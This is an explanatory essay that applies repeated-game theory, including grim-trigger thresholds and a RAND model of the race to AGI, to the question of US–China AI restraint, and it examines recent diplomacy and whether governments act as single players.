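# Limits of repeated-game models for reasoning about United States–China AI restraint

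## The repeated-game argument for mutual AI restraint

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In a repeated game, the same parties face the same choice over and over. Repeated games help explain how rivals who distrust each other can still cooperate when no one can enforce their promises, and political scientists have used them since the 1980s to study arms control, trade and finance. Analysts now use the same reasoning to ask whether the United States and China could each hold back the development of dangerous artificial intelligence (AI), such as systems that escape human control or help people build weapons, without an outside enforcer.

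This is an old problem in international relations. No world government can punish a state that breaks its word, so a state that keeps a promise risks being betrayed by its rival. In *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), Kenneth Oye pointed out that states still cooperate on arms control, tariff truces and financial rescues, and asked why they succeed in some cases and fail in others. He took much of his answer from Robert Axelrod's *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984), which used theory and computer tournaments to show how cooperation can take hold among self-interested players who expect to meet again. Axelrod and Robert Keohane then brought together the practical lessons in *Achieving Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985). The structure of the argument for AI restraint comes from these three works.

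### What restraint could mean

Restraint means that a government limits AI development it could otherwise pursue, or makes its companies do so. Under a pause, both countries would stop training models more capable than the ones they have, for a fixed time or until researchers meet some safety condition. A cap would let training continue below a limit, probably on the computation used to train a single model, since computation requires chips and electricity, which inspectors can at least try to measure. Limits on military use would be narrower. Each side might promise not to build or field weapons that can open fire without a person's decision, without restricting civilian AI.

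The form of restraint determines what counts as cheating. A training run above a numerical cap is a fairly clear breach, if anyone learns of it. A breach of a promise to keep humans in charge of weapons is much harder to identify, because one officer might approve a machine's recommendation in two seconds and another might study it for an hour. Oye notes that during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union held markedly different views of what would violate their Basic Principles Agreement on détente. Modellers set these complications aside and give each government two options, to hold back or to race.

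### A single round

The stage game is the single round of choices that a repeated game plays over and over. For AI, a round might be a year of development. Four letters stand for what a government can get out of it:

- T, the temptation payoff, for racing while the rival holds back
- R, the reward for mutual restraint
- P, the payoff when both race
- S, the "sucker's" payoff for holding back while the rival races

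The example uses the payoffs from Axelrod's tournaments, which were 5, 3, 1 and 0. In each cell of the table, the first number is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese one.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for the United States in both cases. The payoffs are the same for China, so both countries race and each gets 1, although each would get 3 if both held back.

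The same is true of any game with T above R above P above S, which game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. The name comes from a story about two suspects. Each does better by informing on the other, whatever the other does, but if both inform, both get longer sentences than if both had kept quiet.

An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player gains by changing its strategy alone. Mutual racing is the only equilibrium of the single round. Mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, since either government could raise its payoff from 3 to 5 by racing. A treaty that merely records a promise to hold back does not change these payoffs.

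### The shadow of the future

In a repeated game, a government that races this year may lose its rival's restraint in every later year. Oye describes a potential cheater who weighs the immediate gain against the future gains that cheating might sacrifice. The influence of expected later rounds on present choices is usually called the shadow of the future, a phrase Axelrod popularized.

The argument's strength depends on the discount factor, δ (delta), which is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to next round's payoff relative to this round's. With δ at 0.9, a payoff of 3 next year is worth 2.7 today, and a payoff of 3 the year after is worth 2.43. The discount factor reflects both the player's patience and the chance that the game will continue, since, as Oye notes, a change in the game's structure can interrupt the stream of future benefits. The arrival of artificial general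 intelligence, a system that can do most or all work that requires human thought, might be such a change. If a government values next year's payoff at 0.9 of this year's but sees only an 80% chance that the game will continue, its effective discount factor is 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.72.

Repetition does not encourage restraint if both players know which round will be the last. In that round, neither player's choice can affect later rounds, so both race. Restraint in the round before cannot change what happens in the last one, so both race then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Oye thinks this objection has limited importance for international relations because governments generally do not know when the last round will come.

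### The grim-trigger condition

The grim trigger strategy is the simplest way to show how patience can sustain restraint. Each government holds back until its rival races once, then races forever. Restraint can last if neither government would gain by departing from this strategy.

If both follow the strategy, each receives R in every round. Since 1 + δ + δ² + … adds up to 1/(1 − δ), the whole stream is worth

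R + δR + δ²R + … = R/(1 − δ).

A government that races now gets T this round. Its rival then races forever, so the cheater gets P in every later round:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP/(1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good as cheating when

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP,

and gathering the terms in δ gives δ(T − P) ≥ T − R, or

**δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).**

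With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold for δ is (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At that value, restraint is worth 3/0.5 = 6 and cheating is worth the same, 5 + 1 = 6. A more patient government, with δ at 0.8, would get 15 from restraint and 9 from cheating. A less patient one, with δ at 0.3, would get about 4.3 from restraint and 5.4 from cheating, so it would race.

Waiting a few years before cheating makes no difference, because the comparison is the same in whichever round the cheating begins. The threat behind the strategy is also believable. Once either government has raced, each expects the other to race in every round. Against such a rival, racing yields 1 and holding back yields 0, so neither gains by abandoning the punishment alone. When δ is at or above the threshold, the grim trigger is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning that no player gains by departing from it alone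 after any history.

The threshold depends on the payoffs. If a lone racer stood to gain 9 instead of 5, it would rise to 6/8, or 0.75. If mutual restraint were worth 4 instead of 3, it would fall to 1/4, or 0.25. Oye makes the same point, that cooperation becomes more likely as the gains from mutual cooperation grow and the gains from one-sided cheating shrink.

A more dangerous AI race strengthens the case for restraint up to a point, because a lower P reduces the threshold. But if P falls below S, say to −1, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other. A government would then rather hold back alone than race against a racing rival, so the threat to race forever loses its force. Oye adds that repetition can even make cooperation in Chicken harder, because a driver may refuse to swerve today in order to teach the other to swerve tomorrow.

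The grim trigger is also an extreme strategy, and it is hard to imagine a government announcing it. Axelrod's work centred on tit-for-tat, in which a player begins by holding back and then copies the rival's previous move. Its punishments are milder, so sustaining restraint takes more patience. Against tit-for-tat, a government can race once, accept S in the next round while the rival retaliates, and then return to mutual restraint. It gains nothing by doing so only if R + δR is at least T + δS, which means that δ must be at least (T − R)/(R − S). With the same payoffs, this threshold is 2/3, compared with 0.5 under the grim trigger.

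### What the argument assumes

The algebra is not in dispute. Whether it applies to the United States and China depends on six premises:

1. **Each state acts as one player.** The derivation assigns a single payoff and a single choice to each country. The drivers and prisoners of the textbook stories, as Oye remarks, have no factions or bureaucracies to get in the way. Governments do, and his example is close to the AI case: arms suppliers and defence planners tend to resist the cancellation of a weapon even when the cancellation answers a rival's move.

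2. **The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma.** If either government prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, there is no common interest to protect and no amount of patience will help. Oye calls this Deadlock, and he passes on a warning from the political scientist Harrison Wagner to consider it first whenever two parties are in conflict. The error can also run the other way. If each government likes mutual restraint better than racing alone, the two are in a coordination game, where restraint and racing are both stable and each side only needs confidence that the other will hold back.

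3. **The discount factor is high enough.** Both governments have to clear the threshold. One patient government cannot make up for an impatient one, and Oye suggests that leaders in their final term are likely to discount the future more heavily.

4. **Both expect the restrained equilibrium.** Racing in every round is an equilibrium too, at any discount factor, because a government that expects its rival always to race can do no better than race itself. Under a result known as the folk theorem, patient players have a great many other equilibria besides. The grim-trigger condition establishes that restraint can be stable, and the players still have to settle on it.

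5. **The same game recurs.** The derivation uses the same T, R, P and S in every round. Oye considers this requirement "quite restrictive" in practice. Military budgets come close to meeting it, because this year's spending leaves next year's options much as they were. A surprise attack, where attackers have the advantage, does not, because it changes the choices and payoffs that follow.

6. **Each side sees cheating in time.** The formula gives a cheater only one round at T before the punishment starts. If the rival takes k rounds to notice, the cheater collects T for k rounds, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). In the standard example a delay of two rounds raises the threshold from 0.5 to about 0.71, and a delay of four rounds raises it to about 0.84. Axelrod and Keohane likewise counted reliable information and quick feedback among the things that make the shadow of the future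 effective.

If all six conditions hold, the two countries can be expected to maintain mutual restraint out of self-interest. If any condition fails, the argument no longer supports this conclusion, though restraint might still come about for another reason.

### What the two governments have agreed

In September 2026 the two governments held the first AI dialogue under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, during talks in the United States, according to a Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson cited in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington later that month, and the two sides agreed to continue the dialogue and to open a communication channel for AI incidents.

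The US and Chinese statements nearly match. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House version uses "Super Intelligence", President Donald Trump's preferred term for AI, and promises the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese version uses "AI" and "in November 2026". Both say the purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits.

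The incident channel has drawn comparisons with the Cold War "red telephone". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described it as a way for either side to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. Berkowitz (2026) observed in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear in September what kind of incident would justify using the channel. By mid-November, public statements still did not explain who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel could be valuable in an emergency, but it would do little to expose cheating, since a government secretly breaking an agreement would have no reason to report itself.

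Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Си Цзиньпин встретился с Д. Трампом в китайском городе Шэньчжэнь* (2026) reported that Xi called on both countries to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump told NBC that the two leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant. The same article reports that he said that day that he opposed strong regulation of the technology.

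The more specific result came out a day later, when Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He said neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). At the end of the month, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how this would work.

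It is uncertain whether the dialogue held its November session. EconoTimes still described the talks as due on November 17, and no later report of a session has been found. The presidents discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen, but that conversation is not evidence that the dialogue met. They expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The two countries have not agreed to any limit on AI development, such as a pause or a cap on training. Their dialogue involves no commitment to slow down, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). The military understanding concerns who decides to use force and leaves both countries free to build more capable systems. They also continue to compete openly. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips.

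In the terms of the stage game, both countries are racing. The grim trigger cannot end the race, because it prescribes restraint only until a player races, and racing from then on. For the strategy to sustain restraint, the two governments would first have to agree to disregard the rounds already played and set a date on which both begin to hold back.

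## RAND's repeated-game model of the race to AGI

In *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) study when two countries such as the United States and China could both take a careful path to artificial general intelligence (AGI) instead of a fast one. The three are researchers at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research institute in the United States where two mathematicians devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. The paper first models a single decision, then a repeated game in which the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives.

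### A single decision

In the model, each country picks either a baseline strategy, which represents restraint, or an accelerated one, which represents racing and speeds up development by shifting resources away from reducing risk. Restraint here is much milder than a pause, because a country that holds back still works towards AGI, and one of the two countries is certain to develop it.

Four quantities determine the payoffs:

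- A, the payoff to the country that develops AGI first
- B, the payoff to the other country, which can still adopt the technology later
- c, a cost that both countries bear if either one races, covering dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war between great powers
- x, the chance that a country holding back arrives first when its rival races, which is below 0.5

If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance of reaching AGI first. The table shows one country's expected payoffs, and the other's payoffs mirror these.

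| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Race** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

Suppose the rival holds back. A country that races raises its chance of arriving first from 0.5 to 1 − x, and arriving first is worth A − B more than arriving second. It also brings on the cost c. Its net gain is

(1 − x)A + xB − c − (0.5A + 0.5B) = (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

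Abraham and colleagues distinguish two worlds by the sign of this expression. If (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, and the two are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller than c, neither country gains by racing against a rival that holds back, and they are in a coordination game where mutual racing and mutual restraint are both stable.

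With A at 120, B at 20 and x at 0.3, racing alone improves a country's prospects by 0.2 × 100, or 20. If c is 5, a lone racer gets 85 and mutual restraint gives each country 70, so both race and end up with 65 each. If c is 25, a lone racer gets 65, so each country does better to show restraint if it expects the other to do so. Analysts disagree about which game describes the two countries. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, starts from a game whose equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

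Mutual racing remains an equilibrium in both worlds because of how the model treats c. If either country races, both bear c, even if the careful one reaches AGI first, so a country gets no safety from holding back alone. Against a rival that is already racing, a country gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) by racing as well. The gain does not include c because both countries bear it either way.

If the countries instead suffered the damage c only when a racing country won, holding back alone would prevent that damage with probability x. Holding back would then be the better reply to a racing rival once c exceeded (0.5 − x)(A − B)/x, which is about 67 in the example. Above that level, mutual racing would no longer be an equilibrium.

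In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a richer model that also has a point at which racing stops being stable. Two firms can change their speed at any time, and the risk of disaster depends on how far the most capable system has moved ahead of safety research. When the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. At intermediate levels, the firms may either race or let safety catch up, and at high levels unconditional racing is no longer an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that these results might apply to the United States and China.

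### Why the ordinary repeated game does not fit

AGI arrives only once, and its arrival ends the game. A country that cheats in the race to AGI might win outright, leaving no later rounds in which its rival could punish it. For this reason, Abraham and colleagues do not repeat the single decision indefinitely and apply the standard result that patient players can sustain cooperation.

They therefore add a probability, p, that AGI does not arrive in a given round. It arrives with probability 1 − p, in which case the countries receive the payoffs in the table above and play stops. On average, AGI takes 1/(1 − p) rounds to arrive, counting the round in which it arrives. That is two rounds if p is 0.5 and twenty if p is 0.95.

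In every round without AGI, each country earns an interim return from the AI it has already built. The capital C in this table is unrelated to the cost c.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | C | E |
| **Race** | F | D |

Neither country's choice affects p, so racing changes who is likely to develop AGI first and how dangerous it is, but not how soon it arrives. The model therefore cannot represent a pause or a training cap, whose main purpose would be to delay dangerous systems.

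The authors first suppose that each country chooses a strategy at the start and keeps to it. Let u be a country's expected payoff if AGI arrives this round, v its interim return if AGI does not, and q the value of the whole game. If AGI does not arrive, the country collects v and faces the same game again, so

q = (1 − p)u + p(v + q), which gives q = u + (p/(1 − p))v.

The factor p/(1 − p) is the average number of rounds that pass before the one in which AGI arrives. Mutual restraint is an equilibrium if

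(1 − p)[(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < p(C − F).

In the prisoner's dilemma world, the left side is positive, so restraint requires C to be greater than F. Holding back together would have to bring greater benefits than racing alone even before AGI arrives.

Abraham and colleagues say that a high p makes cooperation easier in this version. That is true if C is greater than F, but if F is greater, a high p gives more weight to the temptation to race. For example, in the coordination game above with c at 25, if C is 3 and F is 4, restraint is stable only when p is below about 0.83.

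### The grim-trigger condition with AGI

Restraint is more likely when countries can respond to what their rival has done. RAND's model uses a grim trigger strategy, with the punishment lasting until AGI arrives.

Write M for 0.5A + 0.5B, the expected AGI payoff when neither country races. If both always hold back, each can expect

M + (p/(1 − p))C.

Now suppose one country races. AGI arrives in that same round with probability 1 − p, and the country gets the lone racer's payoff. Otherwise it collects F and enters a future of mutual racing, worth M − c + (p/(1 − p))D. The value of cheating is therefore

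(1 − p)[M + (0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] + p[F + M − c + (p/(1 − p))D].

Since p²/(1 − p) equals p/(1 − p) − p, this simplifies to

M − c + p(F − D) + (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + (p/(1 − p))D.

Restraint holds if it is worth more than cheating. M appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

**c + (p/(1 − p))(C − D) > (1 − p)(0.5 − x)(A − B) + p(F − D).**

The left side is the loss from ending restraint, which consists of the shared cost and the difference between C and D over all the rounds expected before AGI. The right side is the cheater's advantage in the round when it cheats. The cheater is more likely to reach AGI first if AGI comes in that round, and gets a higher interim return if it does not.

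When p is close to 0, AGI is almost certain to arrive in the current round and the condition becomes c > (0.5 − x)(A − B), the same border as in the single decision. When p is close to 1, the term with C − D outweighs the other terms, so restraint is stable if C > D, even if the single decision is a prisoner's dilemma.

The report's policy discussion is more pessimistic than this result. Abraham and colleagues write that if the United States and China both think the benefits of arriving first outweigh the risks, they are "effectively locked in a prisoner's dilemma" and will put speed before safety. Under their own condition, however, such countries could still avoid racing if AGI is far enough off and mutual restraint leaves them better off than mutual racing in the meantime.

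The threat of punishment also has to be believable. RAND's paper assumes in a footnote that a country facing a permanent racer would rather race too. This always holds if D is at least as large as E. If racing together were so harmful that E exceeded D by a wide enough margin, the other country would prefer to keep holding back and the threat would be empty, as it is in Chicken.

### A worked threshold

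RAND's report contains no numerical estimates, so the figures here are purely illustrative. Let A − B be 100, x be 0.3 and c be 5, as in the first example, and let the interim returns be C = 3, D = 1, F = 4 and E = 0. Both the contest for AGI and the interim returns are then prisoner's dilemmas. With these numbers, the condition is

5 + 2p/(1 − p) > 20(1 − p) + 3p.

| p | Average rounds until AGI | Loss from ending restraint | Gain from cheating | Does restraint hold? |
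|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 | 11.5 | No |
| 0.657 | 2.9 | 8.83 | 8.83 | Borderline |
| 0.8 | 5 | 13 | 6.4 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 20 | 43 | 3.85 | Yes |

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p and collecting terms gives 17p² − 34p + 15 < 0. For p between 0 and 1, this holds only when p is above about 0.657. The two countries can sustain restraint only if they expect AGI to be more than about 2.9 rounds away.

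The paper does not specify how long a round lasts. If a round is a year, the threshold is almost three years, and if it is a quarter, the threshold is under nine months. Forecasters differ widely on whether AGI is further away than the threshold.

The threshold also depends on the other numbers. Doubling the first-mover advantage, A − B, to 200 raises it to about 0.77, or 4.3 rounds. Raising the shared cost from 5 to 15 lowers it to about 0.25, so restraint would hold even if AGI were likely in the next round or two.

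The ranking of C and D matters most. If racing together earned 3 a round and holding back together earned 1, instead of the reverse, no value of p would be high enough to sustain restraint. The long-run case for restraint depends on careful development being more profitable than a race in the years before AGI, and Abraham and colleagues offer no evidence that it is.

The model also leaves out ordinary impatience between rounds. The definition of A discounts the benefits that follow AGI, but the model gives a later round the same weight as the present one, apart from the chance that AGI ends the game first. If each government valued the next round at 0.9 times the current one, the threshold would rise from 0.657 to about 0.71.

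### The limitations the authors list

Abraham and colleagues name eleven simplifications that later work could change. The table lists each one with the premise it most affects in the general repeated-game argument.

| Limitation | Premise affected | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| More players, including firms and other states | Each state acts as one player | A deal between two governments may not cover everyone who can race |
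| Second-mover advantage | The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma | If B exceeds A, a country may prefer to let its rival go first |
| Link between speed and payoffs | The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma | Accidents could provoke a backlash that slows the racer, or speed might add no risk |
| Costs and rewards that depend on both countries' actions | The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma | If a joint race did enough extra damage, the game would become Chicken |
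| Link between costs and rewards | The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma | A more valuable AGI might also be more dangerous |
| Development, diffusion and adoption treated as one prize | The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma | The United States may care more about frontier models, and China about widespread use |
| Unequal payoffs | Both discount factors are high enough | Each country would have its own threshold |
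| Moves at different times | Both expect the restrained equilibrium | One country could commit first and let the other respond |
| Differing perceptions | Both expect the restrained equilibrium | One country may see a prisoner's dilemma where the other sees a coordination game |
| Fixed probability of AGI | The same game recurs | Restraint could be stable now and unstable later, or AGI might never arrive |
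| Incomplete information | Each side sees cheating in time | A country may not know what its rival is doing or what it wants |

Unequal payoffs make restraint harder because both countries have to pass the test. Suppose p is 0.7 and the illustrative numbers apply to one country, while the other stands to gain twice as much from arriving first. The first country would hold back because its threshold is 0.657, but the second would race because its threshold is 0.77. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines another kind of inequality by giving one state a technical lead. In some cases the leader prefers to pause, because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, while the state behind it races in the hope of overtaking. This split cannot happen in RAND's model, where the two countries are identical.

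Letting one country move first would help only in the coordination game. There, a country that visibly held back could count on its rival to do the same, which would settle which equilibrium they play. In the prisoner's dilemma, the rival would take advantage of that restraint.

Doubts about the rival can do more damage. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop development permanently, but each learns of the other's decision only after a delay and suspects that its rival may be the kind that never stops. Even if each firm would willingly stop if the other did, every equilibrium ends in disaster when trust is low enough. At intermediate levels of trust in this case, immediate stopping and endless racing are both equilibria. Better monitoring does not always help, because a firm that can quickly confirm its rival has stopped may prefer to wait for that confirmation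 before stopping itself.

The RAND paper recognises that punishment works only if countries can detect cheating, and it recommends ways to verify commitments. But its formula assumes that a country learns by the next round that its rival is racing. In the worked example, the threshold for p would rise from 0.657 to about 0.78 if detection took two rounds, and to about 0.86 if it took four. A threshold of 0.86 means an average wait of roughly seven rounds for AGI.

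The time available for detection may also shrink. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leading country and one six months behind. Both keep adding computing power during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country could advance if it secretly resumed development. In the paper's illustrative calibration, the follower would need 12 months to catch up at the start of the pause but only 5.74 months two years later. Deterring a secret advance therefore requires more monitoring over time, and after about 19 months this monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

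## Whether a government can be treated as one player

The grim-trigger condition and RAND's version of it both assume that each country is a unitary actor. One decision-maker picks the country's move in every round, and the country does exactly what the decision-maker chose. The decision-maker has a single ranking of outcomes and a single discount factor, and neither changes during the game. Oye acknowledges this convention, writing that the contributors to the 1985 symposium on cooperation under anarchy "treat national preferences as sovereign".

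A government can fail to act as one player in three ways. Its factions may want different things, so the country's choice depends on which faction prevails. Leaders lose office, and their successors may not share their aims. Agencies sometimes act without direction from the centre, and the country then makes a move that its leaders did not choose.

### Divided armies and divided governments

The political scientist Joanne Gowa raised this problem in *Anarchy, egoism, and third images* (1986), a review of Axelrod's book. One of Axelrod's main historical cases was the "live and let live" system of the First World War, in which soldiers in opposing trenches avoided killing each other, often for long periods. Axelrod explained these truces as cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma between the units facing each other. But the generals on both sides wanted their men to fight, so if each army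 is treated as one player, the truces were disobedience rather than cooperation. Treating the small units as the players leaves out the commanders, who eventually ended many truces by ordering raids.

The statistician Andrew Gelman later criticised the same example, and acknowledged the earlier review in his blog post *Joanne Gowa scooped me by 22 years*. When a reader objected that soldiers who met only once would do better to shoot, someone replied in the comments that they would still have no individual incentive to risk their lives by shooting. If that is right, the men in the trenches were never in a prisoner's dilemma, although their armies may have been.

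Gowa suggests that some arms races resemble the truces because their causes are domestic, so strategies aimed at the rival may not end them. If domestic demand for weapons is strong enough, a government prefers mutual racing to mutual restraint, and the game is Deadlock. An AI race driven mainly by domestic supporters would be just as hard to stop by threatening retaliation.

Allison (1968), in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis*, described a government as a "conglomerate of large organizations and political actors". He explained the American blockade of Cuba in three ways: as a strategic calculation, as the product of organisational routines, and as the outcome of bargaining among officials. On October 27, 1962, an American U-2 spy plane on an air-sampling flight strayed into Soviet airspace, and Soviet officers in Cuba shot down another U-2 without permission from Moscow. Either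 event could have been mistaken for a deliberate escalation. Both happened in a crisis that should have suited the one-player assumption, since President Kennedy and a small group of advisers were giving it their full attention.

Restraint can be unplanned. The United States never ratified SALT II, the 1979 treaty limiting nuclear arms, but for years it said it would observe the limits. *Realism, Game Theory, and Cooperation* (Jervis 1988) cites press reports from 1986 that the Reagan administration was divided over the treaty and that an Air Force delay was keeping the country within the limits that August. When the United States exceeded them in November, some critics attributed the move to domestic politics, saying the administration wanted to show that the scandal over arms sales to Iran had not weakened it. If these accounts are right, an observer who scored August as cooperation and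 November as defection would have learned little about American strategy towards Moscow.

Internal division can also make agreement easier. At the Bonn economic summit of 1978, West Germany promised extra government spending, Japan promised faster growth and the United States promised to free domestic oil prices. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) argues that the deal was possible only because a powerful minority within each government already wanted what the other governments were demanding. American negotiators occasionally invited their counterparts to press the United States harder on oil imports. Putnam calls this a two-level game, in which leaders negotiate with each other and with domestic groups at the same time. He proposes that scholars write "the state, they" instead of "the state, it". By this logic, a Chinese offer of restraint could strengthen Americans who already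 favour restraint, even if they are too weak to prevail alone.

### How a divided government can keep postponing restraint

Factions in a government may agree about every payoff but disagree about how much the future matters. Suppose that half of a government has a discount factor of 0.9, the other half has a discount factor of 0.5, and the government averages their valuations. Suppose also that mutual restraint is worth 1 more per round than mutual racing (R − P = 1) and that cheating brings a one-time gain of 5.5 (T − R = 5.5). If the rival plays grim trigger, a government that cheats loses 1 in every later round.

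The patient faction values those later rounds at 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …, which adds up to 9. That is more than 5.5, so it would keep the agreement. The impatient faction values them at 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + …, which adds up to only 1, so it would cheat. The average of the two values is 5, which is less than 5.5, so the government as a whole would cheat on an agreement that took effect today.

The government's decision changes if the agreement takes effect next round. The factions discount that round to 0.9 and 0.5, or 0.7 on average, so the gain from cheating is worth 0.7 × 5.5 = 3.85. The loss covers only the rounds after that one and is worth 5 − 0.7 = 4.3. Because the loss exceeds the gain, the government intends to comply. Relative to the round when the agreement starts, the later rounds have a total weight of 4.3/0.7, or about 6.14, which is above 5.5.

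| Rounds until the agreement starts | Average weight of the starting round | Weight of later rounds relative to it | Does the government intend to comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | No |
| 1 | 0.7 | 6.14 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.53 | 7.11 | Yes |
| 5 | 0.31 | 8.60 | Yes |

When the next round comes, the government averages its factions again, gets 5 and decides to cheat. It could sincerely sign an agreement that starts next year and break it on the first day, or it could ask for another year's delay every year. A single player with a constant discount factor never changes its mind like this, because the combined weight of all later rounds relative to the current one is always δ/(1 − δ). In the divided government, the impatient faction cares so little about distant rounds that the patient faction largely determines the plans for them.

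Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, studied groups whose members are each consistent over time but have different discount factors, and who must share at least part of a common stream of benefits. They proved that any collective ranking that respects unanimous preferences, whether or not it averages them, must either follow one member's preferences alone or be inconsistent over time. Majority voting does not solve the problem because, unless the options are severely restricted, one plan can beat a second, the second can beat a third, and the third can beat the first.

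The economists also ran laboratory experiments in which participants chose payment streams for other people whose discount factors differed. Three quarters of the participants favoured the present in the way the theory predicts, and fewer than 2% were consistent over time. Each participant decided alone for a group, so the experiments did not test how ministries or legislatures bargain.

*Collective Intertemporal Choice* (Millner and Heal, 2016) identifies an exception to the theorem. A mixed group can stick to its plan if its members' influence shifts over time in proportion to their discount factors. In the example, the factions start with equal influence, but the patient faction would need about 64% of it one round later. The later rounds would then be worth 0.643 × 9 + 0.357 × 1, or 6.14, as the government had expected, and it would comply. After five rounds, the patient faction would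 need about 95%.

Millner and Heal argue that keeping everyone's influence fixed often describes group choices poorly, though it may be more plausible when one group succeeds another, as generations do. Governments that change at elections seem closer to the second case. A new Congress has no reason to give the impatient side less influence just because its predecessors planned for the long term. A treaty or a law could hold later officials to the original plan if they could not easily repeal it.

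In this example, the reversal also requires the gain from cheating to be fairly large, between 5 and 9 times the per-round value of restraint. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the gain from cheating only equals the per-round value of restraint, and even the impatient faction would be willing to comply. Some strategies can suit every sufficiently patient faction at once, so disagreement about the future does not by itself rule out restraint.

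### Who decides in Washington

Even one person's position can be hard to determine. On September 14, 2026, President Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*, 2026). Three weeks later he announced an AI task force led by the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also said "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

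Trump may have come to take the danger more seriously during these two months, which would mean that American payoffs changed partway through the game. But the statements from October onwards also fit a steadier preference for precautions that require little sacrifice and preserve the United States' lead. Beijing cannot easily tell from these statements which explanation is right, and the two imply different responses to an offer of mutual restraint.

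The president also cannot bind the country alone. A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the senators voting. Putnam uses the term "involuntary defection" for cases where a leader fails to win approval for a deal at home, rather than choosing to break it. An agreement that bypasses the Senate is easier to make, but also easier for the next president to drop. Domestic AI policy has similarly changed between presidents. On his first day back in office in January 2025, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required developers to share safety test results with the government.

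Some members of Congress want far more restraint than the president does. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced development. After Democrats won the November midterm elections, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). Neither proposal is law, and Trump could veto either until he leaves office in January 2029. Roussel and colleagues model each nation as a rational actor, but they acknowledge that presidential elections encourage short-term decisions that may conflict with the country's long-term interests.

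### Who decides in Beijing

China's leadership changes less often than that of the United States. Xi Jinping has more control over his government than an American president, but he does not write every policy. In *Policy Making in China* (1988), a study of energy projects, Kenneth Lieberthal and Michel Oksenberg found that authority was split among ministries and provinces, so large projects required prolonged bargaining. Matt Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023) describes a similar process, in which ideas from scholars, companies and competing agencies help shape rules within limits set by the party leadership.

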